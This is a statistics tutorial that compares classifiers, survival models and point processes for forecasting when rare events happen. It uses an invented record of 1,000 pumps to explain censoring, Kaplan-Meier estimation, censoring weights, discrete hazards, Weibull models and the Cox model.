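# Forecasting when a rare event will happen: classifiers, survival models and point processes compared

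## The forecasting problem and the four approaches

Forecasting when a rare event will happen means assigning probabilities to the possible dates of something that seldom occurs, such as a machine failure, a company default, organ failure in a hospital patient or a large earthquake. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces the problem back to the table of London deaths that John Graunt published in 1662, and to Edmond Halley, who in 1693 worked out the chance of dying within the next year to price annuities. Statisticians, engineers and actuaries developed the subject under several names (survival analysis, reliability analysis, duration analysis), mostly to study lifetimes. Seismologists developed methods for events that recur. More recently, many machine-learning researchers have treated the task as ordinary classification.

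A forecaster can choose among four approaches. The first predicts whether the event will happen within a fixed period, and the second predicts which time interval it will fall in. The third models the rate at which the event happens to units that have not yet experienced it. The fourth models the rate of repeated events, given all earlier ones. These approaches estimate different quantities, so a fair comparison has to start with the question each one is used to answer.

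### Whether, by what date, and when

We can ask whether a company with shaky finances will default, whether it will default within a year, or when it will default. These related questions require different data, and their answers can be checked at different times.

The question "Will this company default?" has no deadline, so only a default can settle it. A company that has paid its debts for thirty years may still default the next year. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine. Doctors can diagnose autism well into adulthood, so a study with limited follow-up can rarely establish that a participant is not autistic.

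A deadline removes this difficulty, at least for companies that stay under observation, because after one year each company either has defaulted or has not. But a deadline also discards information about timing. Suppose a newly installed pump and an ageing one each have a 5% chance of failing within the year. The new pump's risk is almost entirely in the first week, when faulty assembly shows up, while the ageing pump's risk is in the last month, as a seal wears through. The one-year forecast is the same for both pumps, although a maintenance crew would want to visit them at different times.

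Forecasting when an event will happen requires a probability distribution over dates. That distribution gives the probability that the event happens within a year and the probability that it ever happens, but a one-year probability alone isn't enough to recover the distribution.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, also distinguish between scheduled and unscheduled events. An election result arrives on a date known in advance, whereas an insolvency or a volcanic eruption can happen at any time or never. For unscheduled events, they cap the event time at the end of a chosen period and give that end point its own probability, which stands for "later or never". Most practical forecasts include something similar, since data seldom extend far enough to divide that probability further.

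All of this assumes a clearly defined event. USGS, the United States government's earthquake-science agency, requires an earthquake prediction to state the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Forecasting a magnitude-4 earthquake "somewhere in the U.S. in the next 30 days" takes no skill because one is very likely to happen. According to USGS's *ShakeAlert* (2018), nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake in a way that meets the agency's requirements. The agency's scientists can calculate only the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a given number of years.

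### The basic definitions

The event time, T, is the time from a stated starting point until the event happens. Choosing the starting point is part of designing the forecast. In Chen's example of coma patients in intensive care, the clock might start at admission, so "day 3" falls on a different calendar date for each patient. For a pump, it could start at installation, at the last overhaul or on 1 January, and the choice determines which pumps are compared with each other.

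The horizon, τ, is the length of future time that a forecast covers. The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function S(τ) starts at 1 and never rises. The probability of an event within the horizon τ is 1 − S(τ). The base rate is this probability for a whole population, ignoring differences between units. A base rate needs a time period, because machines with a 1% chance of failing each week are far less reliable than machines with a 1% chance each decade.

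Observation of a unit often stops before the event happens, for example because a study ends, a patient moves away, or an owner sells a pump. This is called censoring, and it leaves the analyst with only a lower bound on the event time T. If C is the time at which observation would stop, the record holds Y = min(T, C) and a flag showing whether Y is an event time or a censoring time.

Censoring makes it hard to predict when an event will happen. Leaving out the censored units biases the sample toward short times, because long-lived units are the ones whose events most often fall after the end of the record. Chen points out that patients who have not yet woken from a coma may have abnormal brain activity that makes waking unlikely, and a model trained only on patients who woke would learn little about such cases. Treating censored units as if they would never have the event errs in the opposite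 direction. Standard methods keep these units and use the time observation stopped as a lower bound on the event time. They assume independent censoring, which means that among units with the same recorded features, the time observation stops carries no information about the event time. This assumption fails if operators withdraw pumps that have begun to rattle and nobody records the rattle, and the recorded times alone would not reveal the problem.

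The risk set consists of the units still under observation that have not yet had the event. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at time t among units that have not yet had it. When time comes in slots, the hazard is a probability:

h(k) = P(event in slot k, given no event in any earlier slot)

In continuous time the hazard is a rate, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the event time and S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares this rate to a speedometer reading at one instant. Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1. For example, a hazard of 2 per year that stays constant for one month gives about a 15% chance of the event in that month.

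People easily confuse the hazard with the plain probability that the event falls in a given slot. A newborn has a small chance of dying at the age of 100, because few people get that far, while someone who has just turned 100 has a large chance of dying within the year. The hazard is the centenarian's figure. It leads back to the survival function, because getting past slot k means getting through every slot up to and including k:

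S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

### Death, earthquakes and events that may never come

Some events, such as a patient's death, end the record, while others, such as earthquakes on a fault, can recur within the hour. Engineers make the same distinction between non-repairable units, whose population shrinks as they fail, and repairable systems, which return to service and can fail again. NIST uses "failure rate" and "hazard rate" only for non-repairable units. For repairable systems it uses "rate of occurrence of failures", the mean number of failures per unit of time.

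Sources do not use the term "failure rate" uniformly. Idaho National Laboratory, a United States centre for nuclear research, applies it in its glossary to both repairable and non-repairable systems, with a different meaning for each. For a repairable system, the rate multiplied by a short interval is approximately the expected number of failures in that interval. For a non-repairable system, the same product is approximately the probability that a unit still working at the start of the interval fails during it.

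For repeated events, the counterpart of the hazard is the conditional intensity, the expected rate of events at time t given all past events. The two traditions are more alike than their terms suggest. Hoga and Lehmann quote the statistician David Vere-Jones, who wrote in 1995 that problems like earthquake forecasting "fall into the same category as forecasting lifetimes". If the clock restarts after every earthquake, the wait for the next one can be treated as a lifetime. Restarting the clock discards information about earlier earthquakes, unless the analyst includes it as a feature.

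Then there are events that may never come. A company can vanish in a merger without ever defaulting, and many people never develop a given disease. In such cases the survival function levels off above zero. If a fraction p of the units is susceptible to the event, and S₁(t) is the survival function of those units alone, then

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₁(t)

Mixture cure models, named for patients whose illness does not return, estimate p and S₁(t) together. Because of censoring, a unit with no event on record may be one that will never have the event or one that has not had it yet. Weng and Engelhard note that the data can separate these groups with certainty only if follow-up is long enough to cover the event times of all susceptible units, in which case the survival curve reaches a plateau. With shorter follow-up, a model with few susceptible units and a model with many susceptible units but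 slower events can fit the same records about equally well.

### A thousand pumps

An invented record of 1,000 pumps illustrates the definitions. Time is measured from the start of quarter 1 for every pump. A pump that fails leaves the risk set permanently. Pumps that leave for other reasons, such as a sale or a lapsed service contract, do so at the end of a quarter, so they are at risk for that whole quarter.

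| Quarter | At risk at the start | Fail during the quarter | Leave observation at the end | Still working and under observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 18 | 82 | 800 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 192 | 600 |
| 4 | 600 | 12 | record ends | 588 |

Over the year, 48 pumps fail, 364 leave early and 588 are still working when the record ends. The last two groups are censored, although the 588 were observed for all four quarters and some of the 364 for only one. The record gives only the quarter of each failure, not the day. Such data are common, and NIST calls them readout or interval data.

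Most of the difficulty comes from the 364 pumps that left early. Each worked for at least a quarter, which is some evidence, but there is no record of whether it failed within the year.

### What each approach would ask about the pumps

A fixed-horizon classifier outputs one number, the probability that the event happens within a set horizon. For the pumps, it would estimate how likely a pump is to fail within four quarters, given its age, load and vibration. The classifier makes no assumption about timing within the horizon, since failures on the first and last days get the same label.

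A plain classifier, though, needs a yes or no label for every training unit. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) shows the usual way of assigning one. It uses a 180-day horizon, so a patient who dies on day 200 counts as event-free. It excludes patients whose status at 180 days is unknown, because labelling them event-free would assume that they survived the full period. The same rule would label 48 pumps yes and 588 no, and exclude the other 364 from the training data. *The Cost of Binarizing Survival Outcomes in Clinical Prognostic Modeling* (2026) reports that a large fraction of clinical machine-learning studies still convert event times into yes/no labels. It argues that this discards when events occur and treats patients inconsistently depending on how long they were followed.

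A time-slot classifier divides the future into slots and gives each slot a probability of containing the event, usually with a final slot for "later". Here the five slots would be the four quarters and any time after them. The classifier assumes that timing within a slot does not matter, and its probabilities need not follow a pattern from one slot to the next. DeepHit, a neural network that Chen presents, produces slot probabilities like these.

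Time slots also let a model use part of a censored record. *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) gives the rule for a close relative of the time-slot classifier, in which each training example pairs a unit with one of several horizons. Horizons that end before the unit's censoring time are known negatives, and later ones are excluded because their status is unknown. A pump that leaves observation after quarter 2 therefore still provides evidence about the first half of the year.

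Survival analysis models the hazard and derives each unit's survival function from it. An analyst would ask what share of the pumps still running at the start of a quarter will fail during it, and how vibration or load changes that share. Besides independent censoring, many survival models assume something about how the hazard changes over time. In David Cox's proportional hazards model, probably the most widely used, a given difference in features multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age.

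A point process model describes events that repeat. It outputs the conditional intensity, a rate that changes as new events arrive. Its main assumption is about how past events affect the current rate. In the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model (ETAS), which seismologists use, every earthquake raises the rate of later ones. The pump table suits this kind of model poorly because each pump fails at most once and quarterly totals don't show the order of the failures. A point process would fit better if an owner repaired every failed pump and logged the date of each failure. The model could then forecast how many failures to expect next week, given the dates of all the failures so far.

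### What "rare" can mean

Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, measure rarity as a percentage of the data. They call events "extremely rare" if they make up at most 1% of the data, "very rare" between 1% and 5%, and "moderately rare" between 5% and 10%. For questions of timing, a single percentage groups together situations that have little in common.

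An event can be rare for any one unit, such as a company. Most companies never default, and those that do have usually not defaulted before, so the forecaster has to learn the timing from other companies' defaults. An active seismic region, by contrast, produces many small earthquakes, so the forecaster can rely mainly on the region's own past.

Events can also be rare per time slot, which depends partly on how the analyst divides time. The pump record contains 3,300 pump-quarters (1,000 + 900 + 800 + 600), of which 48, or about 1.5%, contain a failure. That makes failures "very rare". If the analyst divides the record into weeks instead, it has roughly 43,000 pump-weeks, about 0.1% of which contain a failure, and the same failures become "extremely rare".

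Finally, there may be few events in the whole record. In *Mining with Rarity*, Weiss points out that a class making up 1% of the rows has 10 examples in a dataset of a thousand rows and 100,000 in a dataset of ten million. Weiss calls a shortage of examples absolute rarity and a low share relative rarity. Similarly, NIST notes that a reliability test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information about the failure rate than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. The 48 failures in the pump record are probably enough for a usable estimate of the average failure rate, but rather few for learning how a dozen sensor readings change it.

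## What fixed-horizon and time-slot classifiers estimate

Only 636 of the 1,000 pumps have a one-year label, because the other 364 left the record early. The estimated one-year failure rate ranges from under 5% to over 7% depending on how an analyst treats those 364, before the model includes any features such as load or vibration.

### Three answers to the one-year question

Counting the departed pumps as survivors gives 48/1000 = 4.8%. This is too low because some pumps will have failed after they left. The 90 that left after quarter 1, for example, could still have failed in the remaining three quarters. If the departed pumps failed at the same quarterly rates as the others, about 11 of the 364 had unrecorded failures within the year.

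Dropping the departed pumps gives 48/636 = 7.5%, which is too high, because a pump that fails in quarter 1 is counted even if its service contract would have ended in the summer, while a pump that works all year is counted only if its owner kept it under observation all year. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* describes the same bias toward early events.

The third option is to multiply the quarterly survival rates and subtract the product from 1, which gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 5.9%. Each rate uses every pump at risk in that quarter, so a pump that left after quarter 2 counts only in the first two rates. The product is the Kaplan–Meier estimator of the survival function. It is sound if the pumps that left would have failed at the same rates as those that stayed, which is what independent censoring means when there are no features.

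The errors are larger at longer horizons because more pumps have left by then. In the table below, "dropped" means excluding the pumps whose status at the given horizon is unknown.

| Horizon | Departed pumps counted as survivors | Departed pumps dropped | Quarterly rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 quarters | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 quarters | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
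| 4 quarters | 4.8% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

When a model uses features, mishandled censoring can also distort which units look risky. *Limitations of Binary Classification for Long-Horizon Diagnosis Prediction* (Loh, Hill and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 43,536 children in Duke University's health system to compare a time-slot network with a classifier that counted every child without a recorded diagnosis as a negative. For attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the mean age at diagnosis was 6.2 years, many children left the records too early for a diagnosis to appear. The classifier ranked a child diagnosed with ADHD by age 7 above a child known to be undiagnosed at that age 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The time-slot network did so 72% of the time.

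On the ordinary version of the same measure, which counts children who left early as undiagnosed, the classifier scored higher, at 75% against 64%. It had given low probabilities to children with short records, which raised its score on this flawed test. Training only on children with at least five years of follow-up weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

Loh and colleagues also ran an experiment on recurrent ear infections, which doctors usually diagnose early enough for the diagnosis to appear in the records. They cut the training records off at 1.2 years of age or earlier and tested on the full records. The classifier now predicted too few diagnoses, while the time-slot network remained well calibrated. Since only the censoring had changed, this is fairly direct evidence that censoring caused the classifier's error.

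### Repairing the label with weights

An analyst can keep an ordinary yes/no classifier and correct its training data by inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The analyst first estimates G(t), the probability that a unit is still under observation at time t. Each unit with a known label then gets the weight 1/G, with G taken at the event time or the horizon, whichever comes first. Units censored before the horizon get a weight of zero. The analyst can then train any classifier that accepts weights.

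At the end of quarter 1, 990 pumps were still working and 900 of them stayed under observation, so a working pump had a 900/990 = 0.909 chance of being observed in quarter 2. The shares for quarters 3 and 4 are 800/882 and 600/792. The third column below shows the running product of these shares.

| Outcome | Pumps | Chance of still being under observation | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
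| Failed in quarter 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Failed in quarter 2 | 18 | 0.909 | 1.10 | 19.8 |
| Failed in quarter 3 | 8 | 0.825 | 1.21 | 9.7 |
| Failed in quarter 4 | 12 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| Worked all year | 588 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 941.3 |
| Left early | 364 | – | 0 | 0 |

The weighted counts add up to 1,000, and 58.7 of them are failures. This gives the same 5.9% as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each pump that worked all year represents itself and 0.6 of a similar pump that left.

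Dropping units does work in one situation, when the analyst knows every unit's censoring time, including those of units that had the event. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) shows that no correction is then necessary. For example, if the file holds the end date of every service contract, the analyst can keep only the pumps whose contracts cover the full year. This means also dropping the recorded failures on shorter contracts, which an analyst who filters on missing labels would keep.

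The weights are accurate only if the estimate of G is accurate. Using a single curve for all pumps assumes that departures are unrelated to the features. If heavily loaded pumps both leave sooner and fail more often, G has to depend on load, and Piller and colleagues recommend estimating it with a Cox model or a survival forest. Weights also become unstable when few units of some kind remain under observation until the horizon. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) fits a weighted logistic regression of this kind and sets a floor of 0.02 on the estimated probability of remaining under observation, so no patient's weight exceeds 50. The floor keeps the computation stable but doesn't correct a wrong model of who leaves.

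Weighting also wastes some information. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014), which used such weights to predict cardiovascular events within five years, points out that censored patients still provide partial information. Yet a pump that left after nine months gets a weight of zero. Its time in service helps to estimate G, but the classifier is not trained on its load and vibration readings.

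### One yes/no question per pump per quarter

The discrete-time methods that use all of this information start from a likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the whole record. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that maximize this probability. A pump that fails in quarter k contributes f(k), the probability of failing in that quarter, to the likelihood. A pump that leaves at the end of quarter k contributes S(k), the probability of surviving through that quarter. Under independent censoring, the probability of leaving at a particular time is a separate factor that does not involve the failure probabilities, so the analyst can ignore it.

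Failing in quarter k means getting through every earlier quarter and then failing, so

f(k) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(k − 1)) × h(k)

Each pump's contribution therefore splits into one factor for each quarter in which it was at risk:

| Pump | What happened | Labels, quarter by quarter | Factors in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failed in quarter 3 | 0, 0, 1 | (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3) |
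| B | Left after quarter 2 | 0, 0 | (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) |
| C | Worked all year | 0, 0, 0, 0 | (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × (1 − h(4)) |

Let y be 1 in the quarter in which a pump fails and 0 in every other quarter. The logarithm of the likelihood is then a sum over all pumps and all quarters at risk:

log L = Σ [ y log h + (1 − y) log(1 − h) ]

This is the log-likelihood of a yes/no classifier trained on unit-period data, a table with one row for each pump in each quarter it was at risk. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, credit this observation to a 1975 paper by Brown. Here the rows are the 3,300 pump-quarters counted earlier, 48 of them labelled 1. Any classifier that fits probabilities to these rows by maximum likelihood estimates the discrete hazard. With the quarter as its only feature, it recovers the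 observed shares 10/1000, 18/900, 8/800 and 12/600.

No row needs a weight or a guessed label. Pump B supplies two negatives and no further rows, because nothing more is known about it. The factors for one pump come from the chain rule of probability, so the method does not assume that the pump's rows are independent. Dependence between rows does matter when the analyst tests the model. Piller and colleagues keep all rows of a unit on the same side of any split between training and test data, because otherwise the model would be tested on near-copies of its training rows.

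The analyst also has to include each row's quarter as a feature. Without it, the model can only fit the average of 48/3300, or 1.5% per quarter, which implies a one-year failure probability of 5.7% and hides the alternation between 1% and 2%. In a logistic regression that only adds a term for each quarter, load multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor all year. Adding interactions between load and quarter lets that factor vary by quarter. Tree-based models and neural networks can learn such interactions without the analyst specifying them.

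Some features, such as a vibration reading taken at the start of each quarter, may also change from row to row. This works for forecasting one quarter ahead, but forecasting four quarters ahead would require vibration readings that do not exist yet.

Resampling the rows to balance the two labels changes the hazards, and an analyst who does it has to correct for it afterwards.

### Hazards or slot probabilities

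The fitted hazards convert directly into the output of a time-slot classifier:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | – |
| Slot probability | 0.0100 | 0.0198 | 0.0097 | 0.0192 | 0.9413 |

A model can also produce the second row directly, without computing the first. DeepHit does this, with positive outputs that sum to 1. A pump that fails in quarter 3 contributes the probability of slot 3, as in ordinary classification with five classes. A pump that leaves after quarter 2 contributes the sum of the probabilities of quarter 3, quarter 4 and "later", because its failure falls in one of them. Kvamme and Borgan stress that this sum makes the training objective differ from the usual multi-class one.

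The hazard and slot models have the same likelihood, written in different parameters. With no features and no penalties, both give the numbers in the table. They can differ once the analyst restricts the model. Suppose strong vibration doubles a hazard of 20% per quarter to 40%. A hazard model can describe this with one coefficient that applies in every quarter. The slot probabilities change by factors of 2.0, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8, because more pumps fail early and fewer remain to fail later, so a slot model needs a different coefficient for each quarter. At the lower hazards in the pump record, the same doubling changes the slot probabilities by factors between 1.9 and 2.0. When events are rare over the whole period, hazards and slot probabilities are nearly equal, and any difference in performance has to come mostly from the penalties and the training procedure.

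The penalties typically added to the likelihood differ between models. Multi-task logistic regression, a 2011 method that Kvamme and Borgan show to be a slot-probability model in another notation, penalises coefficients that vary sharply from one slot to the next. DeepHit adds a penalty for ranking pairs of units in the wrong order, and Chen notes that the user has to tune its weight relative to the likelihood. On average, the true probabilities give the best likelihood, but a second objective can move the model's estimates away from them. Kvamme and Borgan report that, in earlier work, DeepHit ranked units very well but its survival probabilities were poorly calibrated. Nnet-survival, a neural network with one hazard output per slot, uses the plain likelihood.

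### Survival stacking and pseudo-values

With unit-period data, the analyst has to choose the time slots. *Survival stacking* (Craig, Zhong and Tibshirani, 2021) avoids that choice by adding rows only at the times when an event happened. At each event time, every unit in the risk set gets a row, labelled 1 if it had the event and 0 otherwise. In the paper's smallest example, one of three units has an event, a second leaves, and then the third has an event. The stacked table has three rows for the first event and one for the second. If the 48 failures in the pump record all happened at different times, and departures still came at the ends of quarters, the stacked table would have about 39,500 rows and the same 48 positives.

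Logistic regression on stacked data gives coefficients close to those of Cox's proportional hazards model. In a sample of breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, the coefficient for tumour grade was 0.36 in the Cox model and 0.37 in the stacked regression, and the coefficient for hormonal treatment was −0.28 in both. The coefficients match closely only when each event is improbable for any one member of the risk set, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. The match is worst near the end of a study, when few units remain.

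Pseudo-values are another way to include pumps that left before the year ended. To get a pump's pseudo-value for one-year survival, the analyst computes the Kaplan–Meier estimate with all 1,000 pumps and again without that pump, then subtracts 999 times the second estimate from 1,000 times the first. A pump that left after quarter 1 gets 0.951, the estimated probability of surviving the other three quarters. One that failed in quarter 1 gets 0, and one that worked all year gets 1.02. A pump that failed in quarter 4 gets −0.59, because it also represents failures among pumps that had left by then. Since pseudo-values are not yes/no labels, the analyst needs a regression model. Piller and colleagues warn that the basic method requires censoring to be unrelated to both the features and the event time.

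### Choosing the slots

Wide slots make the timing less precise, while narrow slots are often empty and can add parameters to the model. As slots shrink, the discrete hazard divided by the slot width approaches the continuous-time hazard rate. The effect of slot width on accuracy depends heavily on sample size and has to be measured.

The obvious grid has slots of equal width. Kvamme and Borgan instead propose placing the edges so that the Kaplan–Meier curve falls by the same amount in each slot. If failures were spread evenly within each quarter, four such slots for the pumps would end after about 1.2, 2.0, 3.2 and 4.0 quarters. The slots are narrowest in quarters 2 and 4, where failures are most common.

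In the pump record, pumps leave only at the ends of quarters, which is convenient but unusual. Suppose instead that the 192 pumps that left in quarter 3 had left evenly throughout the quarter. Counting them all as at risk for the full quarter gives a hazard of 8/800 = 1.0%, which is too low, and leaving them all out gives 8/608 = 1.3%, which is too high. The Nnet-survival paper recommends counting a unit in a slot if it was observed for at least half the slot, which gives 8/704 = 1.1%.

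Kvamme and Borgan leave such units out because many studies observe units only at the slot edges. If an inspector visits at the end of each quarter, a pump that left during quarter 3 was last seen working at the end of quarter 2, and nobody would have recorded a failure just before it left. The right rule depends on how the data were collected. Survival stacking avoids the problem because each unit leaves the risk set at its exact event or censoring time.

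### Timing inside a slot and after the last one

A fixed-horizon classifier estimates one point on the survival curve and gives no forecast of timing before or after it. Time-slot and discrete-hazard models estimate the curve at the slot boundaries but not between them. Taken literally, a model with quarterly slots gives a stepped survival curve, with all of a quarter's failures on its last day.

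A forecast for the middle of a quarter requires an assumption about how failures are distributed within the quarter, and Kvamme and Borgan describe two. Constant density spreads failures evenly across a slot, so survival falls in a straight line and the hazard rises. Constant hazard keeps the daily risk the same for units still working, so somewhat more failures occur early in the slot. The difference is negligible for the pumps, since both assumptions give a survival probability of 0.951 halfway through quarter 4. If survival drops from 0.9 to 0.3 within a slot, however, constant density gives 0.60 at the midpoint and constant hazard gives 0.52. Neither assumption would recover a burst of failures in a new pump's first week, because detecting that requires narrower slots or exact dates.

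For the pumps, the last slot, "later", has a probability of 0.9413, and the model doesn't estimate how that divides between next year, the next decade and never. According to Kvamme and Borgan, the original DeepHit did not allow for survival beyond the last slot. With only four quarterly slots, such a model would have to predict that every pump fails within the year, even though 588 pumps were still working. Chen avoids this by making the final slot a placeholder for all times beyond the grid.

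Discrete-hazard models have no separate slot for "later", because the probability left after the last hazard is the probability that the event happens later. They can also appear to forecast further ahead. If the quarter is a numeric input, the classifier will return a hazard even for quarter 9. A logistic regression extends its fitted trend, and a decision tree typically repeats its value for the last quarter in the training data. These later hazards come from the form of the model, since the record has no pumps at risk after quarter 4.

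### Forecasts that contradict one another

Some users need only a few horizons, such as two quarters and three quarters, and train a separate classifier for each. The probability of failure within three quarters can't be smaller than the probability within two, but training the classifiers separately doesn't enforce this. The two classifiers may learn from different pumps, since more labels are missing at the longer horizon, and random error affects each fit differently. For one pump they might give 3.1% within two quarters and 2.8% within three, which would mean a −0.3% probability of failure in quarter 3.

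A single classifier that takes the horizon as an additional feature can share information across horizons, but its forecasts can still contradict each other. Kim and colleagues take this approach with tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. They suggest two repairs. Clipping prevents the survival probability from rising as the horizon lengthens, which changes the pump's forecasts to 3.1% and 3.1%. Isotonic regression replaces the failure forecasts with the closest sequence that never decreases, which is 2.95% and 2.95% if both forecasts count equally. Both repairs imply that the pump cannot fail in quarter 3, which is arithmetically possible but implausible.

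Consistent forecasts can also share a bias. If the analyst labels each pump only at horizons where its status is known, as described earlier, every label is correct. But the training data at four quarters then contain 48 failures and 588 survivors, which again gives an estimate of 7.5%, which is too high. Kim and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to events before the horizon. In the four-quarter data, a failure in quarter 1 gets a weight of 0.62 and a pump that worked all year gets a weight of 1, which lowers the estimate to 5.9%. These weights are the earlier censoring weights multiplied by a constant for each horizon. No weight exceeds 1, so no single unit can dominate, and distant horizons with few remaining units count for less in training.

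Hazard and slot-probability models cannot predict a lower probability of failure by a later date than by an earlier one. In a hazard model, each additional slot multiplies the survival probability by a number no greater than 1, provided every hazard lies between 0 and 1, so the probability of failure cannot fall. A slot-probability model adds up the probabilities of failure in each slot up to the date, and this sum cannot fall if none of them is negative.

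## Hazard models in continuous time

With time slots, the survival function is a product of one factor per slot. As the slots shrink, the product becomes an exponential, and the analyst no longer has to choose a grid. The hazard at time t is then a limit:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to 0

Over a very short time Δ, a working unit fails with a probability of about h(t)Δ. So S(t + Δ) ≈ S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ), which means that the survival function falls at the rate h(t)S(t). Dividing by S(t) gives the identity that Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, use to link the two functions:

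h(t) = −d ln S(t) / dt

Integrating from 0 to t, with S(0) = 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

H(t) is the cumulative hazard. The pumps' one-year survival probability of 0.941 corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.0605. Any hazard curve with that area under it over the first year gives the same one-year forecast, but when the pumps fail, within the year and after it, depends on the shape of the curve.

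### Exponential and Weibull models

The exponential model has a constant hazard λ, so S(t) = exp(−λt). Age makes no difference: a pump that has run for ten years is as likely to fail next year as a new one. The Weibull model adds a shape parameter k, and its scale η is the time by which 63% of units have failed:

h(t) = (k/η) × (t/η)^(k − 1) and S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k)

If k is below 1, the hazard falls with age, as it does when faulty assembly shows up early. If k is 1, the model is exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with age, as it does when parts wear out. The three models below each give a pump a 5.9% chance of failing in its first year.

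| Shape k | Hazard | Fail in year 1 | Survivors of year 1 that fail in year 2 | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 5.9% | 2.5% | 131 years |
| 1 | Constant | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.5 years |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to age | 5.9% | 16.6% | 3.4 years |

The medians lie far beyond a one-year record, so they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape. A single Weibull curve also can't describe pumps that fail often when new, seldom in middle age and often again when old, because its hazard never changes direction.

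### The Cox model on four pumps

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, avoided choosing a shape. In the Cox model, the hazard of a unit with feature x is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can be any function of time. Let x be 1 for a heavily loaded pump and 0 for a lightly loaded one, so that the ratio of their hazards is θ = exp(β). Pumps 1 and 3 are heavily loaded, and pumps 2 and 4 are lightly loaded. Pump 1 fails in month 2, pump 2 in month 5 and pump 3 in month 6. Pump 4 is still working when its observation ends in month 9.

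At each failure, the Cox model takes the time as given and calculates the probability that this particular pump, out of all those at risk, would be the one to fail. This probability is the pump's hazard divided by the sum of the hazards in the risk set. The baseline h₀(t) is a factor in every hazard, so it cancels.

| Month | Pumps at risk | Pump that fails | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (heavy), 2 (light), 3 (heavy), 4 (light) | 1 | θ / (2θ + 2) |
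| 5 | 2 (light), 3 (heavy), 4 (light) | 2 | 1 / (θ + 2) |
| 6 | 3 (heavy), 4 (light) | 3 | θ / (θ + 1) |

The product of the three factors is the partial likelihood. It is largest at θ = 2.56, so the estimated hazard of a heavily loaded pump is about two and a half times that of a lightly loaded one. Pump 4 never fails, but it counts in all three denominators. (Four pumps are far too few for a usable estimate, of course.)

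The factors do not include the months themselves. If the failures had come in months 2, 50 and 600, and pump 4 had left after that, the estimate would still be 2.56. Cox points out that the results depend only on the order of the times when features do not change over time. The fitted ratio therefore ranks pumps by risk but does not predict when any of them will fail.

Predicting failure dates requires an estimate of the baseline hazard. The Breslow estimator, a common choice, adds a step to the cumulative baseline hazard at each failure, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the relative hazards in the risk set. Here the steps are 0.140, 0.219 and 0.281, which add up to 0.640. A lightly loaded pump has a 53% chance of surviving past month 6 (exp(−0.640)), and a heavily loaded one has a 19% chance (exp(−2.56 × 0.640)).

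The heavily loaded pump's survival probability drops below one half in month 5, so that is its median lifetime. The lightly loaded pump's never drops that low within the record, and the Cox model has no baseline after the last failure, so it can't estimate that pump's median lifetime. This is why Wang and colleagues describe estimating event times as relatively easy with parametric models such as the Weibull but awkward or even impossible with the Cox model. When events are rare, the survival probability usually stays above one half for the whole record.

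Cox's example was a trial with 42 leukaemia patients, half of whom took the drug 6-MP. The estimated relapse hazard was 5.2 times as high in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 13.5. A Weibull model fitted to the same data had a shape parameter of 1.3, just significantly different from 1. Cox attributed this mostly to a lack of early relapses in the treated group.

### Logistic regression with shrinking slots

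Logistic regression on unit-period data (one row per unit per slot) is close to the Cox model when slots are short. In the logistic model, a feature multiplies the odds of failure in a slot, p/(1 − p), while in the Cox model it multiplies the cumulative hazard over the slot, −ln(1 − p). The last column of the table below gives the odds ratio that corresponds to a doubled hazard.

| Probability of failure in the slot | Odds | Cumulative hazard | Odds ratio when the hazard doubles |
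|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.01005 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.105 | 2.11 |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.357 | 2.43 |

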